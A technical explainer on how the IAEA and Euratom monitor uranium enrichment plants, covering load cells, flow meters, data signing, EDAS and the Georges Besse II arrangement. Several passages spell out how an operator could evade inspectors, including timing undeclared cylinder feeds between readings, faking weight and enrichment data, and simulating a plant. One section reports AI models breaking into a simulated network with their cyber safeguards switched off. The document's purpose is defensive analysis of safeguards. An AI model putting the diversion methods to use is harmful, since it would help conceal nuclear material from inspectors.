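A second trial that year, at the Global Nuclear Fuels reactor fuel factory in Wilmington, North Carolina, dealt with protecting the data. *Authentication and Interpretation of Weight Data Collected from Accountability Scales* describes how the team passed readings from the factory's official scales through a commercial communication server that authenticated and encrypted them. The team could work out from the protected data how many full and empty cylinders the staff had weighed and how heavy each one was.

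A server like this can protect readings only after it receives them, so it doesn't protect against tampering with the scale. An accountability scale also records only the cylinders that workers bring to it. An operator could keep an undeclared cylinder off the scale, but would find it harder to avoid the load cells in the feed station.

### How often should the IAEA take a reading?

Garner and Whitaker, in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*, studied how much accuracy inspectors lose if they receive weights only occasionally. Their model plant turns 9,258 tonnes of natural feed a year into 1,552 tonnes of product at 3.0% and 7,706 tonnes of tails. It uses about 780 feed cylinders, 720 product cylinders and 649 tails cylinders. They gave each step in the simulation, such as connecting the hoses or cooling a cylinder, a random but realistic duration, and repeated the calculation up to 50,000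 times for each interval between readings.

The model treats the first reading above zero as a cylinder's starting weight and the last one as its final weight. A feed cylinder typically stays full for around four hours after loading, while workers connect it and remove impurities. It then empties at roughly 140 kg an hour over about three and a half days. If the first reading comes ten hours after loading, the cylinder may already be more than 800 kg lighter, and the inspectors' record of the feed will be too low by that amount.

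The table shows how much these badly timed readings would make the load cell data differ from the plant's true accounts over a year, even though no uranium is missing.

| Time between readings | False uranium-235 discrepancy | Same, if hoses add 7 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3,563 kg | 8,309 kg |
| 12 hours | 562 kg | 1,493 kg |
| 6 hours | 185 kg | 667 kg |
| 4 hours | 83 kg | 310 kg |
| 3 hours | 37 kg | not reported |
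| 2 hours | 8 kg | 27 kg |
| 1 hour | 0 kg | −6 kg |

With readings every four hours, the false discrepancy is larger than the 75 kg that inspectors are trying to detect. Readings every three hours cut it to about half that amount. Most of the remaining error comes from the feed. Product cylinders fill slowly, and full product and tails cylinders stay in place for eight to ten hours before anyone disconnects them. Garner and Whitaker therefore suggest that feed stations may need readings every two hours, but that every six hours may be enough for product and tails.

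Hoses can add to the weight on the scale. If only one of a cylinder's two key readings includes the hose, the measured transfer is wrong by the weight of the hose. At two-hour intervals, 7 kg hoses produce an error of about 104 kg of uranium-235 on the feed side and 72 kg on the product side. These errors mostly cancel, so the table shows only 27 kg. A small overall discrepancy therefore doesn't prove that the individual weights are right. Garner and Whitaker propose an extra reading whenever someone opens or closes the door of a station.

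The study did not model an operator who deliberately exploits the gaps between readings. Based on its typical times, an operator would need about five and a half hours to connect a feed cylinder, let it cool after feeding and disconnect it. If inspectors took one reading a day at a known time, the operator could do all this between readings and still have more than 18 hours for feeding, enough for about 2,600 kg of UF6 at the normal rate. The station would look empty at both readings. With readings every two hours, the operator would not even have time to connect and disconnect the hoses.

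### What the weights give away

The reason to limit readings is to protect operators' secrets, some of them commercial and some related to nuclear proliferation. Weights and enrichments together show how much separation a plant achieves, and anyone who also knows the number of centrifuges can estimate the performance of a single machine. Frequent readings could add details such as how quickly the plant recovers from a stoppage. Storage isn't a reason to limit them, since the software on Oak Ridge's model needs only about 2.5 gigabytes a month to record 100 sensors every second.

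Taking fewer readings hides these short-term details but not the yearly totals, which inspectors can work out from the cylinders anyway. Another option is to record data often but let very little of it leave the plant. Goldston and colleagues suggest that each instrument might send out just two bits, perhaps every six hours. One would show whether the instrument is working, and the other whether operations look normal or need a human check. They add that operators would probably also want limits on the data stored inside the instruments.

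Two bits would reveal almost nothing about the plant, but staff in Vienna could not use them to recalculate a balance. The staff would have to rely on the site's software and on whoever chose its alarm thresholds. If the instruments kept no detailed records, inspectors who arrived after an alarm would have little to examine.

### How accurate are the load cells?

Garner and Whitaker expect each load cell weighing to have an uncertainty of 9 kg for a large cylinder and 1.8 kg for a product cylinder. The combined uncertainty in their model plant's annual balance is only 486 kg of UF6, or 2.27 kg of uranium-235. A hidden 12.5-tonne feed cylinder would far exceed that uncertainty.

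The low total depends on the errors being random, so that readings that are too high largely cancel those that are too low. If every feed transfer were wrong by 9 kg in the same direction, the total error would be 780 × 9 = 7,020 kg of UF6, containing about 34 kg of uranium-235.

Temperature could cause this kind of error. Feed stations heat cylinders to about 80°C, and withdrawal stations cool them to about −25°C, but manufacturers usually correct their load cells only for temperatures between −10°C and 40°C. For *Observed Temperature Effects on Load Cells*, Mattingly, Garner and Whitaker put eleven load cells with no weight on them in a chamber and varied the temperature from −30°C to 80°C. The worst was off by 214 kg at about 80°C, but it had come from a working scale with a known temperature problem. The others had much smaller errors, though several failed to meet their manufacturer's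 specifications.

If a load cell is always wrong by the same amount, subtracting the empty weight from the full weight removes the error. This doesn't work if the station was cool for one weighing and hot for the other, because the error can change with temperature. Inspectors would need to know the temperature as well as the weight, or wait for the station to return to the temperature of the first weighing.

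### Who owns the load cells?

Load cells normally belong to the operator, so they are not fully independent. Garner and Whitaker assume that the IAEA copies the weights from an operator-owned controller in the plant. Someone who reprogrammed the controller could send false weights to the inspectors and keep the true ones. Cryptography can show that nobody has changed the data since the IAEA's equipment received them, but not that they were correct to begin with.

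Krichinsky and colleagues suggest comparing the load cells with the plant's accountancy scales, which weigh each cylinder before and after it goes to a station. This comparison would catch a faulty load cell or a clumsy attempt at fraud. But the operator usually owns both instruments and could falsify both sets of readings to match, unless inspectors had independently tested the accountancy scales.

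A better solution is to give the inspectors their own sensor under the same cylinder. Whitaker and Garner (2016), in *Building Confidence in Approaches for Monitoring the Weight of UF6 Cylinders*, describe four ways to do this:

- stacked load cells, with one cell on top of another so that both carry the same weight;
- dual-bridge load cells, which have two separate sets of sensors in one body;
- authenticated load cells, which protect the signal at the sensor;
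- combinations of these.

With the first two, the operator and the IAEA would each have their own signal. But protecting the sensor may affect its accuracy. In the temperature tests, a dual-bridge cell with a protective enclosure welded on had much larger errors than one with the same specifications and no enclosure. Mattingly and colleagues suspect that the welding caused the larger errors. Even a perfect sensor would weigh only what rests on it, so inspectors would still need to know that nothing else was supporting part of the cylinder.

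### Measuring the flow in the pipe

Goldston and colleagues propose putting flow monitors next to the OLEMs and under the IAEA's seal. The inspectors would then have their own figures for both the enrichment and the amount of uranium passing through each header pipe, whichever cylinder it came from. The amount follows from a simple equation:

mass per second = gas density × speed × cross-section of the pipe

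A pipe with a cross-section of 0.008 square metres carries about 0.038 kg of gas per second, or 137 kg an hour, if the gas moves at 7 metres per second and has a density of 0.68 kg per cubic metre at 40 Torr and 57°C. The speed and pipe size are invented, but they give a flow close to what one of eight units would need in a plant the size of Garner and Whitaker's model.

At this rate, about 1,200 tonnes would pass through the pipe in a year. A steady error of 1% would be 12 tonnes, nearly a full feed cylinder, so a flow meter is a poor substitute for scales in an annual balance. The meter would be more useful over a few days. If a hidden cylinder supplied the whole flow for three and a half days, the meter would record more than 11 tonnes of UF6 beyond what the declared cylinders had supplied. Even a 5% error over that period would be only about 0.6 tonnes.

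Goldston and colleagues describe the simplest and most complex of the possible designs. The simplest narrows the pipe at one point and measures the drop in pressure across it, but installing it means cutting into the operator's pipework. The most complex would work from outside the pipe. It fires pulses of neutrons into the gas to split some of the uranium atoms, then times how long the fragments take to reach a detector downstream. In 2016 the sealed flow monitor was a recommendation for future development, and no finished instrument existed.

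Acoustic sensors can also measure flow without opening the pipe, by sending pulses of ultrasound through the pipe wall and across the gas. Pulses that travel with the flow arrive sooner than pulses that travel against it, and the difference gives the gas's speed. The strength of the signal depends partly on the gas's density. Industry already uses such meters, but *UF6 Density and Mass Flow Measurements for Enrichment Plants using Acoustic Techniques* explains that the gas pressure in centrifuge plants is around a hundred times too low for commercial models.

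Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried to close that gap. In *Final Report on the Viability of Acoustic Techniques*, Ramuhalli, Anheier and colleagues (2019) measured the density of still UF6 at 10 and 50 Torr with an uncertainty of 5%, using about five minutes of data. They believed an hour of data would reduce this to about 1%, but lacked the resources to test it. They tested flow measurement only with dry air, because a loop of flowing UF6 would have cost too much. They left the effect of wall deposits for later work.

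The 1% goal came from OLEM's own target. Ramuhalli and colleagues thought the goal could reasonably be relaxed, because OLEM had in practice achieved an uncertainty of a few percent over four hours or more. The remaining work listed in the 2019 report included designing a robust field unit and testing how flow affects the density reading. No plant trial appears to have followed.

### An automatic station for checking cylinders

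The IAEA also wants to check the contents of cylinders without relying on the operator's scales. Smith, Miller and colleagues note in *Viability Study for an Unattended UF6 Cylinder Verification Station* (2016) that the agency's own portable load cells are relatively imprecise. The proposed Unattended Cylinder Verification Station would belong to the IAEA. It would weigh, identify and film each cylinder and measure its radiation.

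The station uses gamma rays to measure enrichment near the cylinder's surface, and neutrons to measure uranium-235 throughout. Most of the neutrons are due to uranium-234, a rare isotope whose share also rises during enrichment. Its alpha particles knock neutrons out of the fluorine in UF6. The software has to assume a ratio between the two isotopes to convert the neutron count into a mass of uranium-235. A later scan can also show whether the contents still match the first scan.

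The team tested a prototype for eight months from April 2015 at a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina. The prototype scanned product-type cylinders more than 300 times, for at least seven minutes each time. The team used 229 of these scans in its analysis and excluded others because radiation from nearby cylinders had distorted the readings.

For enrichments between 1.5% and 4.95%, a detector system from Pacific Northwest met or beat the IAEA's precision targets for handheld instruments in every group of cylinders. A neutron system from Los Alamos beat the targets for cylinders from a single plant, but not for the full mixture from many plants. The ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 can vary between plants, which may explain the difference. The Pacific Northwest system had errors of more than 30% for two of the three natural uranium cylinders. The prototype sent its data through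 an encrypted connection but did not digitally sign them.

A further trial in 2019 covered 268 cylinders, containing uranium that ranged from depleted to 4.95% enriched (McDonald, Zalavadia and colleagues, 2022, *Gamma-Ray Enrichment Analysis of Field-Trial Data from an Unattended Cylinder Verification Station*). The developers had to cancel a final American trial in 2020. Brim (2021), in *Longstanding Nuclear Safeguards Project Wraps up with a System Sendoff*, reported that after nearly 13 years of development, the laboratory would ship the prototype to Vienna later in 2021 for the IAEA to test. There appears to be no published report of routine use since then.

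If the station enters service, it could reduce the IAEA's dependence on the operator's scales for declared cylinders. An operator could still keep an undeclared cylinder away from the station, so the IAEA would also need load cells in the feed and withdrawal stations, flow meters on the pipes, or cameras along the routes between them.

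## How do the IAEA and Euratom authenticate shared equipment?

Many of the sensors inspectors would like to use, including the load cells in feed and withdrawal stations, already belong to the operator. Adding a second set costs money, and Ross, Baldwin and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication* that lack of space, safety rules or poor access often make it impossible. The IAEA also has a legal reason to share, because its standard agreement with states obliges it to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

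*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the benefits and risks of sharing equipment. Sharing can give inspectors data that they could not get from strictly independent equipment. It can also split the costs, disrupt the operator less, and reduce the time that inspectors and technicians spend near radiation. But data from a shared device is harder to protect, and the extra protection can cost more than sharing saves. A partner who knows exactly how the device performs and can see its readings is better placed to defeat it. Outsiders may also doubt that the IAEA reached its conclusion independently.

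The IAEA therefore decides case by case. Everyone who shares the equipment has to join a formal joint use arrangement, which the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) says the parties can include the IAEA, a regional authority such as Euratom, the state's regulator and the operator.

Specialists must also look for weaknesses in the system as the partners will use it. They do this even if the IAEA reviewed the same model before authorising it for inspections, because sharing changes who can get near the device and who sees its data. If the equipment does not meet the requirements, the parties can agree on other measures to compensate.

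### Why treat a partner as an adversary?

The reviewers test each design against what Tolk and Zendel call the "National Level Threat". They assume an adversary who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and who can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on. This adversary has a country's computing power, cryptographers and factories, and can make exact counterfeits of damaged parts. The reviewers also assume the adversary has plenty of time and complete physical access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including the signal cables.

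Authenticating safeguards equipment is far more demanding than ordinary industrial security, where the owner of a plant wants the locks to work. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes the assumed adversary as the plant operator, supported by the host state. An article published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, criticises the IAEA for often overlooking this difference. Its examples include two types of seal that American laboratories developed for domestic use. The laboratories' staff said they had modified the seals before the IAEA adopted them, but the critics examined the seals and found only very minor changes.

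Partners often ask the IAEA, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would often allow the partners to alter the equipment or the data. The IAEA's conclusion would then depend on the honesty of the party it was checking. Only the agency's Director General can order an exception. People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with IAEA equipment. Tolk and Zendel write that, without adequate protection, the only valid answer is "I don't know".

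The assumption burdens honest operators, who must accept protections against something they never intended to do, but the protections also benefit them. Tolk and colleagues note that if the data is unprotected, a simple error or interference by an unknown person could put a legitimate plant under suspicion of diverting uranium. The operator would then have no good way to show that the instrument's record was wrong.

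### Sealing the sensor and the cable

In safeguards, "authentication" can apply to equipment or to data. Equipment authentication means checking that an instrument is genuine, works as designed and has not been altered. Data authentication is a cryptographic check on the readings. Shared equipment needs both, since a tampered instrument could produce false readings with valid signatures.

Protection starts with a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing that leaves a visible or recorded sign if someone opens it. The enclosure has to cover the sensor, any cable that carries raw readings, the electronics that process them and the memory that holds the secret keys. A strong, locked cabinet is not enough unless the IAEA has certified it as tamper-indicating, because someone might pick the lock without leaving evidence. Equipment in transit or in storage needs the same protection whenever an unauthorised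 person could reach it.

Inspectors then have to examine the enclosures. Tolk and colleagues call for systematic and random checks of every tamper-indicating surface, including those that can be reached only from scaffolding. On each visit, plant staff have to leave their work to escort the inspectors. Designers can reduce this burden by keeping the protected area small and building in sensors that detect and report intrusions. With several layers of such sensors, inspectors may need to examine the surfaces only when something looks wrong.

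Tolk and colleagues describe one system in which long cables ran from the sensors to the electronics that digitized their signals. The builders had not put the cables inside tamper-indicating conduit, so workers later had to fit several hundred metres of it, with sealed junction boxes, into the finished plant. This cost much more than it would have during construction, and inspectors then had to check all the boxes. Placing the electronics close to the sensors would have made much of the conduit unnecessary, because an instrument can sign digital data before sending it along an ordinary cable.

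### What the instrument signs

An instrument that makes digital signatures has a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can have the public key, which is good only for checking signatures. For each reading, the instrument puts together a message

M = (d, i, n, t)

where d is the reading, i identifies the instrument, n is a counter that goes up by one with each message, and t is the time. It then calculates

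s = Sign(private key, H(M))

H is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of digits. Even a tiny change in the message gives a completely different string. The instrument sends M and s together. The inspectors' computer calculates H(M) again from the message it has received and runs

Verify(public key, H(M), s)

which gives the answer "valid" or "invalid".

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) calls data trustworthy if it comes from the intended source, has not changed on the way and belongs to a particular time. Inspectors use the signature to verify the source and detect any changes. A counter or a time value is enough to detect a resent old message, and including both also gives inspectors the date they need for their analysis.

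Suppose message number 5,210 from a load cell gives a weight of 9,340 kg at 14:00. If the figure changes to 9,240 kg on the way to the inspectors, H(M) no longer matches and the check fails. If the same message arrives again the next day, its signature is still valid, but its number has already appeared and its time is out of date. If message 5,212 follows 5,210, the inspectors know that one is missing.

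Some systems instead use a message authentication code, with one secret key for both creating and checking the code. This works well if one inspectorate controls both ends of the line, but poorly for shared equipment, because every partner who can check a reading can also forge one. Ross and colleagues therefore prefer public-key signatures, which let the operator and the inspectorate both check the data without letting either forge a reading that the other would accept.

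### What a valid signature can't show

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message. To conclude that the message came from the instrument, inspectors also have to be confident that the key never left the enclosure, and that confidence depends on the seals. The time in the message is accurate only if the clock inside the instrument is accurate.

Nothing in the calculation shows that the reading is correct. The information passes through several steps:

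process → sensor → digital reading → signature → inspector

The signature protects data only against changes made after signing. If heat distorts a load cell's output, or an OLEM gets a bad pressure reading, the wrong result will still carry a valid signature. Tolk and Zendel assume that the adversary can also alter the conditions of a measurement without touching the instrument. The same limit would apply to a signed log from a chipmaking scanner.

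| Problem | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a reading after signing | The signature check fails |
| Someone sends an old reading again | The counter repeats or the time is out of date |
| Readings go missing | The counter skips a number |
| Someone opens the instrument | Seals, tamper sensors or an inspector's examination |
| The sensor is wrongly calibrated | Tests with reference weights or gas of known enrichment |
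| The sensor is accurate but does not see the whole process | Cameras, inspections or another instrument elsewhere |

The last two rows need physical evidence, and some of it has to come from someone other than the operator. This is why Tolk and Zendel want the arrangement to state how the partners will handle calibration. If the operator's technicians adjusted a sensor alone and the IAEA then sealed it, the seal would preserve any error they had made.

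### Who sees the data, and when?

Signing a reading does not hide it, so the IAEA also has to encrypt any data it wants to keep from its partners before that data leaves the enclosure. Tolk and Zendel advise the agency to treat anything that leaves the enclosure unencrypted as already shared.

An operator could exploit even an accurate reading by seeing it before making a declaration. Suppose a cylinder holds 2,260 kg of UF6 and random error makes the inspectors' instrument read 2,256 kg. An operator who knew this could declare 2,256 kg, match the inspectors exactly and leave 4 kg out of the accounts. Without seeing the reading, the operator would have to guess, since the instrument could just as easily have read 2,264 kg. The IAEA therefore tries not to release measurements until it has the operator's declaration. If the declaration is electronic, its arrival can trigger the release immediately.

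Some readings have to stay secret for longer. The IAEA warns that an operator might be able to use a long series of them to predict an instrument's future errors, so the data may need protection until the next calibration. Information about the instrument's condition can also be sensitive. For example, a report that its backup battery has failed would show when it was vulnerable to a power cut, so inspectors may keep the report confidential until a technician has made the repair.

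Holding back data works for an instrument that the operator doesn't need from minute to minute, but not for a load cell that plant staff use to tell when a cylinder is full. Tolk and colleagues accept that a joint use arrangement may not be appropriate if the delay would cause the operator serious problems. The IAEA can still use operator data that does not meet its full requirements, either by adding other safeguards or by treating the data as supplementary information to compare with its own measurements. Those uses are more realistic for process load cells than full joint use, unless the inspectors have a separate sensor whose readings the operator can't see.

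The partners also give up control of the software. The IAEA has to approve every upgrade and normally installs it, since new software could change what the instrument measures or signs. A large change may require a new vulnerability review. IAEA staff also maintain the security-critical parts, which saves the operator money but can delay repairs until they arrive. If the operator agrees, the staff may be able to do some of the work remotely over an encrypted connection. The instrument then has to authenticate the commands it receives, such as a clock reset, as carefully as inspectors authenticate its readings.

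### One instrument for two inspectorates

When the IAEA and Euratom share an instrument, they can close it with common seals, which serve both inspectorates but don't give them equal access. Under the terms that Tolk and Zendel describe, the IAEA's partner, which may be a regional authority such as Euratom, can't open the equipment unless the IAEA is present. On paper, Euratom is therefore a potential adversary, even though it is also an inspectorate.

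With public-key signatures, both inspectorates can independently verify the same message. Each can then compare the reading with the operator's declarations and its own inspection results before drawing a separate conclusion. However, if a shared load cell reads 20 kg too low, both inspectorates will receive the same wrong weight, so their agreement does not make the weight more likely to be right.

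The IAEA and Euratom also need compatible data systems. Finch and colleagues describe Euratom's RADAR software, which collects and reviews data, and the IAEA's RAINSTORM standard for instruments that send data in real time. RAINSTORM uses public-key cryptography, and OLEM complies with it. Agreeing on such details is easier before the plant is built.

Euratom's 2025 safeguards regulation should help with this. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025) approved it in February, and the European Commission brought it into force on 6 July, replacing the 2005 rules. Companies planning a new enrichment plant must send the Commission a preliminary declaration as soon as they settle the main design options, so that safeguards can influence the plans. They must then submit the complete technical description at least 200 days before the first nuclear material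 arrives.

The Commission's inspectors have six months from the declaration to send their initial observations. If they had only the complete description, and it came at the deadline, their comments could arrive less than three weeks before the uranium. By then it would be too late to move electronics or lay conduit cheaply, so planning for shared instruments depends on the early declaration.

According to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear safety inspectorate, the annex with the new design questionnaires has applied since 16 December 2025, but many of the old annexes remain in use until October 2028.

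### Copying the operator's data near the sensor

The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) gives inspectors a signed copy of data from the operator's own instruments. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed it with the European Commission. In April 2010 the developers demonstrated an early version at the Commission's Joint Research Centre in Italy, using data from a scale, a pressure sensor and a laser rangefinder.

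A small box on the cable between the instrument and the operator's computer lets the operator's signal pass through while a receiver inside reads it. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, explain that an electrical barrier lets data pass only towards the inspectors, so a fault or a command on their side can't affect the plant. This is probably the most important feature for many operators, because a scale that stops working can hold up production.

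The box gathers the bytes into packets without interpreting them and labels each packet with its start and end times, its size, the input port and the box's identity. It then signs and encrypts the packet and sends it to the inspectors' computer. The box also sends regular "heartbeat" messages to show that it is working, which helps inspectors tell a quiet day at the plant from a failed box.

Sandia and Euratom tested two of the boxes in 2015 at Springfields, a Westinghouse nuclear fuel factory in England. They connected one to a barcode scanner and the other to a scale, at a portal where UF6 cylinders enter and leave the site. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings over nine months. The team compared the copies with the operator's records and found that every one was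 correct. The team could also combine the two streams to get a fuller account of activity at the site than either stream gave alone.

Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant. The perfect score is good evidence that EDAS copies data reliably in an industrial setting. It does not show whether the scale was accurate, because the team checked the copies against data from the same scale. The trial also did not test EDAS against an operator who was trying to cheat.

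The prototype was not ready for such a test. Hymel and Thomas list several faults that came to light during the trial:

- The clock reset itself whenever the box lost power.
- The box could not detect that someone had disconnected the operator's signal cable, or that data was passing along wires in the cable that should have been idle.
- The cryptographic keys had no tamper-indicating enclosure around them.

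The first fault undermines the time stamp and the last undermines the signature, though neither changed the count of correct copies. In the next version, Sandia added detection for cable problems and a battery to keep the clock running. The new clock is accurate to five parts per million, or less than three minutes a year. If someone opens the enclosure, the box destroys its private key within about 50 microseconds so that nobody can use the key to sign false data.

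These additions raised the cost of parts from about $270 to about $370 per box in a batch of ten. Over the life of an installation, vulnerability reviews, protected cables and visits by inspectors would probably cost far more than the electronics.

EDAS falls between joint-use equipment and operator data in the inspector's custody in how much control it gives inspectors. The operator can't revise a reading once the box has signed it, which is much better than receiving a spreadsheet at the end of the month. But the operator still owns the sensor and sees the readings no later than the inspectors do. Thomas and colleagues present EDAS as a complement to inspector-owned instruments, useful for explaining anomalies and as a backup. Ross and colleagues hoped that manufacturers would eventually build the protection into the sensors themselves, so that data would travel through less unprotected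 cable before being signed.

### When the cryptography gets old

In 2026, AI changed the outlook for cryptography and network security. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents working with human cryptographers found easier ways to forge signatures and factor keys in an old form of RSA, a widely used public-key method. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had no planted weakness, but it had no active defenders either, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The next day, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries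 affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to methods that can resist quantum computers.

None of these findings concerned a safeguards instrument, but they matter because an instrument may stay in a plant for many years after its designers chose its cryptography. The IAEA bases its key lengths on how long data must stay secret or protected from change, and that calculation will be wrong if a method weakens sooner than expected. EDAS used RSA by default in 2010. By 2016 its designers had switched to elliptic-curve signatures with 233-bit keys. These are about as strong as 2,048-bit RSA against ordinary computers, but a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both.

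Inspectorates therefore need instruments whose keys and algorithms they can replace without replacing the sensor. EDAS's modular design should make this easier, but changing the algorithm on shared equipment could still require a new vulnerability review and a visit to every site. Installing updates remotely would avoid the visits, but it requires a connection into the instrument. A data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction, would keep intruders from using that connection but would also block the updates. As automated intrusion improves, the case for using a one-way link and accepting more visits grows stronger, at least for instruments that rarely need new software.

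Signing near the sensor also limits the damage from a break-in elsewhere. Tolk and colleagues mention one installation where authenticated safeguards data travelled over the host country's network and was stored on its computers. An intruder there could delete data and read anything unencrypted, but could not produce new readings with valid signatures unless the private key had leaked or the signature method had failed.

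Old records also need protection, because a signature is convincing only while nobody else could have made it. If a signing method used in 2026 became easy to forge in 2040, an inspector reviewing a plant's history could no longer tell from the signature alone whether a 2026 reading was genuine or made up later. The inspectorate can prevent this by keeping its own copies in secure storage, or by adding a newer signature and time stamp to the archive before the old method fails.

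## When have inspectors relied on an operator's own data?

Since November 2020, the IAEA has based much of its work at one large enrichment plant on measurements that the operator makes with its own equipment. Orano runs the plant, Georges Besse II at Pierrelatte in southern France, which reached full capacity in 2016. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues describe the arrangement in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*. They work for the French government's Euratom office, the European Commission and the IAEA, so they also helped to set up or use the system they report on.

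Under the original, conventional plan from 2008, inspectors would come every month. Orano would keep every cylinder that had arrived or come out of the process since the last visit so that the inspectors could check a random sample. At a plant this big, that took a lot of staff time and held up many cylinders. In the same year, Orano, the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA began working on an alternative that would collect the operator's data continuously.

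### From the load cell to the Euratom server

The partners had to decide where to copy the weight data. They could have split the electrical signal as it left each load cell and given one branch to the inspectors, but they judged this unrealistic. Vial and colleagues don't give the technical reasons. Damico (2011) mentions some likely ones in *Louisiana Enrichment Services Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Authentication Issues*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories about a similar plan in the United States. Load-cell signals are weak, and the cables may need shielding against noise and tampering. If the cells under a cylinder produced 20 millivolts for a load of 20 tonnes, one kilogram would change the signal by only a millionth of a volt, and a poor splice could spoil both the operator's reading and the inspectors'.

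Splitting the signal would also have added only limited security, because both branches carry the same false weight if someone props up a cylinder. Damico warns that separate IAEA electronics on a shared sensor can make inspectors overconfident, and reports that reviewers who assessed vulnerabilities preferred giving the IAEA its own sensor.

Secrecy counted against a direct connection too, so the partners agreed that Orano would supply weights at fixed intervals. They chose to take them from the plant's programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that collect readings from the stations. The data now travels in four steps:

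1. The load cells send an analogue signal to a local weight controller, which turns it into a digital weight.
2. A programmable logic controller collects the weights.
3. The data passes through a concentrator, which combines the controllers' output, and a data diode pointing out of the plant.
4. Euratom's servers store the data in dedicated rooms with no connection to the outside world.

The servers receive load-cell weights every ten minutes. They also receive enrichment figures from Orano's online mass spectrometers, at intervals that differ for feed, product and tails. When a cylinder enters or leaves the process area, they receive its weight from the accountancy scales. Ten minutes is much shorter than the two hours that Garner and Whitaker suggested for feed stations. At the feed rate in their model plant, a cylinder loses only about 23 kg in that time, so a badly timed reading causes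 little error.

The diode protects Orano's highly automated plant, where malicious code from the inspectors' computers could have caused a serious accident. Orano also maintains a terminal that checks every software update for the Euratom system before installation. This check is reasonable for safety, but an inspectorate that treats the operator as a possible adversary would want to be sure that nothing in the update changed during it.

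The partners call the system the EC Server. On the scale of control, it falls under operator data held in the inspector's custody. It resembles the electronic mailbox, except that deposits are automatic and an operator has minutes rather than a day to change an entry.

### What Inspector Studio calculates

Inspectors analyse the data with Inspector Studio, a program developed by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. For any chosen period, the program finds all the cylinders that fed a module (one of the plant's production blocks) or were filled from it. It then checks whether the amounts of uranium and uranium-235 balance. It uses the accountancy scale's weight for a cylinder if there is one and the load cell's weight if not, and compares the two when it has both.

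Richir, Lebrun and colleagues (2017) add in *Development and Functionalities of a Software Tool to Perform the Monitoring* that the program identifies each cylinder automatically and calculates its contents without using the operator's declaration, so inspectors can compare its figure with the declared one. The program also plots the ratios between the feed, product and tails flows, which should match the plant's declared operation.

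If the masses balance, Inspector Studio can calculate the enrichment of a product cylinder from the enrichment reported for the tails, or the other way round. In the earlier example with 1,000 kg of natural uranium, the feed contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, the tails at 0.25% contain 2.23 kg, and the product weighs 108.5 kg, so

product enrichment = (7.11 − 2.23) ÷ 108.5 = 4.5%

This calculation is sensitive to small errors in the tails figure because there is much more tails than product. If the tails were really at 0.26%, the product would be at about 4.42%. The reverse calculation is less sensitive, since an error of 0.1 percentage points in the product figure changes the tails result by only about 0.012 percentage points.

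When the enrichment is stable, the program lists all the product cylinders filled during that time. These should have the same enrichment, so a laboratory sample from one is a useful check on the whole group.

An inspector who weighs a full cylinder in a storage yard has to know its empty weight and assume that everything inside is UF6. But someone could have added ballast, and Damico notes that adding or removing weights is an easy way to falsify an empty weight. A filling curve that rises at the normal rate for several days at a withdrawal station makes it much more likely that the contents came from the centrifuges.

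### How much would an operator have to fake?

An operator who changed one set of readings would usually make them inconsistent with another set. To feed in an unrecorded cylinder without creating a discrepancy in the material balance, Orano would have to make its feed station look empty, divert the extra product and tails into other unrecorded cylinders, and falsify the weights at those stations as well.

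Enriching the uranium further would change the weights even more. At the same tails enrichment, 1,000 kg of natural uranium yields 108.5 kg of product at 4.5% but only 23.3 kg at 20%, so the ratio of feed to product would rise from about 9 to about 43.

A smaller change in enrichment is easier to hide because false figures for product and tails can still balance. If the product were really at 5.0% and the tails at 0.189%, the operator would have to falsify the figures from both mass spectrometers but none of the weights.

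| Deception | False data needed | Physical check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding in an unrecorded cylinder and hiding its output | Weights at feed, product and tails stations | Seeing which stations are in use |
| Making 20% product and reporting 4.5% | Product and tails weights, and product enrichment | Sampling the gas, or weighing finished cylinders |
| Making 5.0% product and reporting 4.5% | Product and tails enrichment | Sampling the gas or the finished cylinders |

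The number of readings makes the data harder to fake, since each station sends 144 weights a day and a false filling curve has to look realistic throughout. But Orano owns all the data streams, so they don't independently confirm one another. An operator with enough skill and control over the plant's computers could simulate a plant running as declared and send inspectors the output, in which the weights and enrichments would agree perfectly.

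Unannounced visits make that much riskier. Inspectors see which feed stations are occupied and take gas samples from the header pipes for laboratory analysis, then compare the results with the server's record for the same time. The operator can't predict the visits or change the record afterwards. The samples are especially important for the third deception in the table, which can't be detected from the weights. Inspectors still look around the cascade halls, where they might notice portable feed and withdrawal equipment that bypasses the monitored stations.

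These visits are more likely to expose a long deception than a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors made six visits a year on random days. The chance that at least one visit would fall within a particular week is about 11%, and within a particular month about 40%. An operator who had to keep up a simulation for a whole year would face all six visits, though inspectors might not notice anything even when present.

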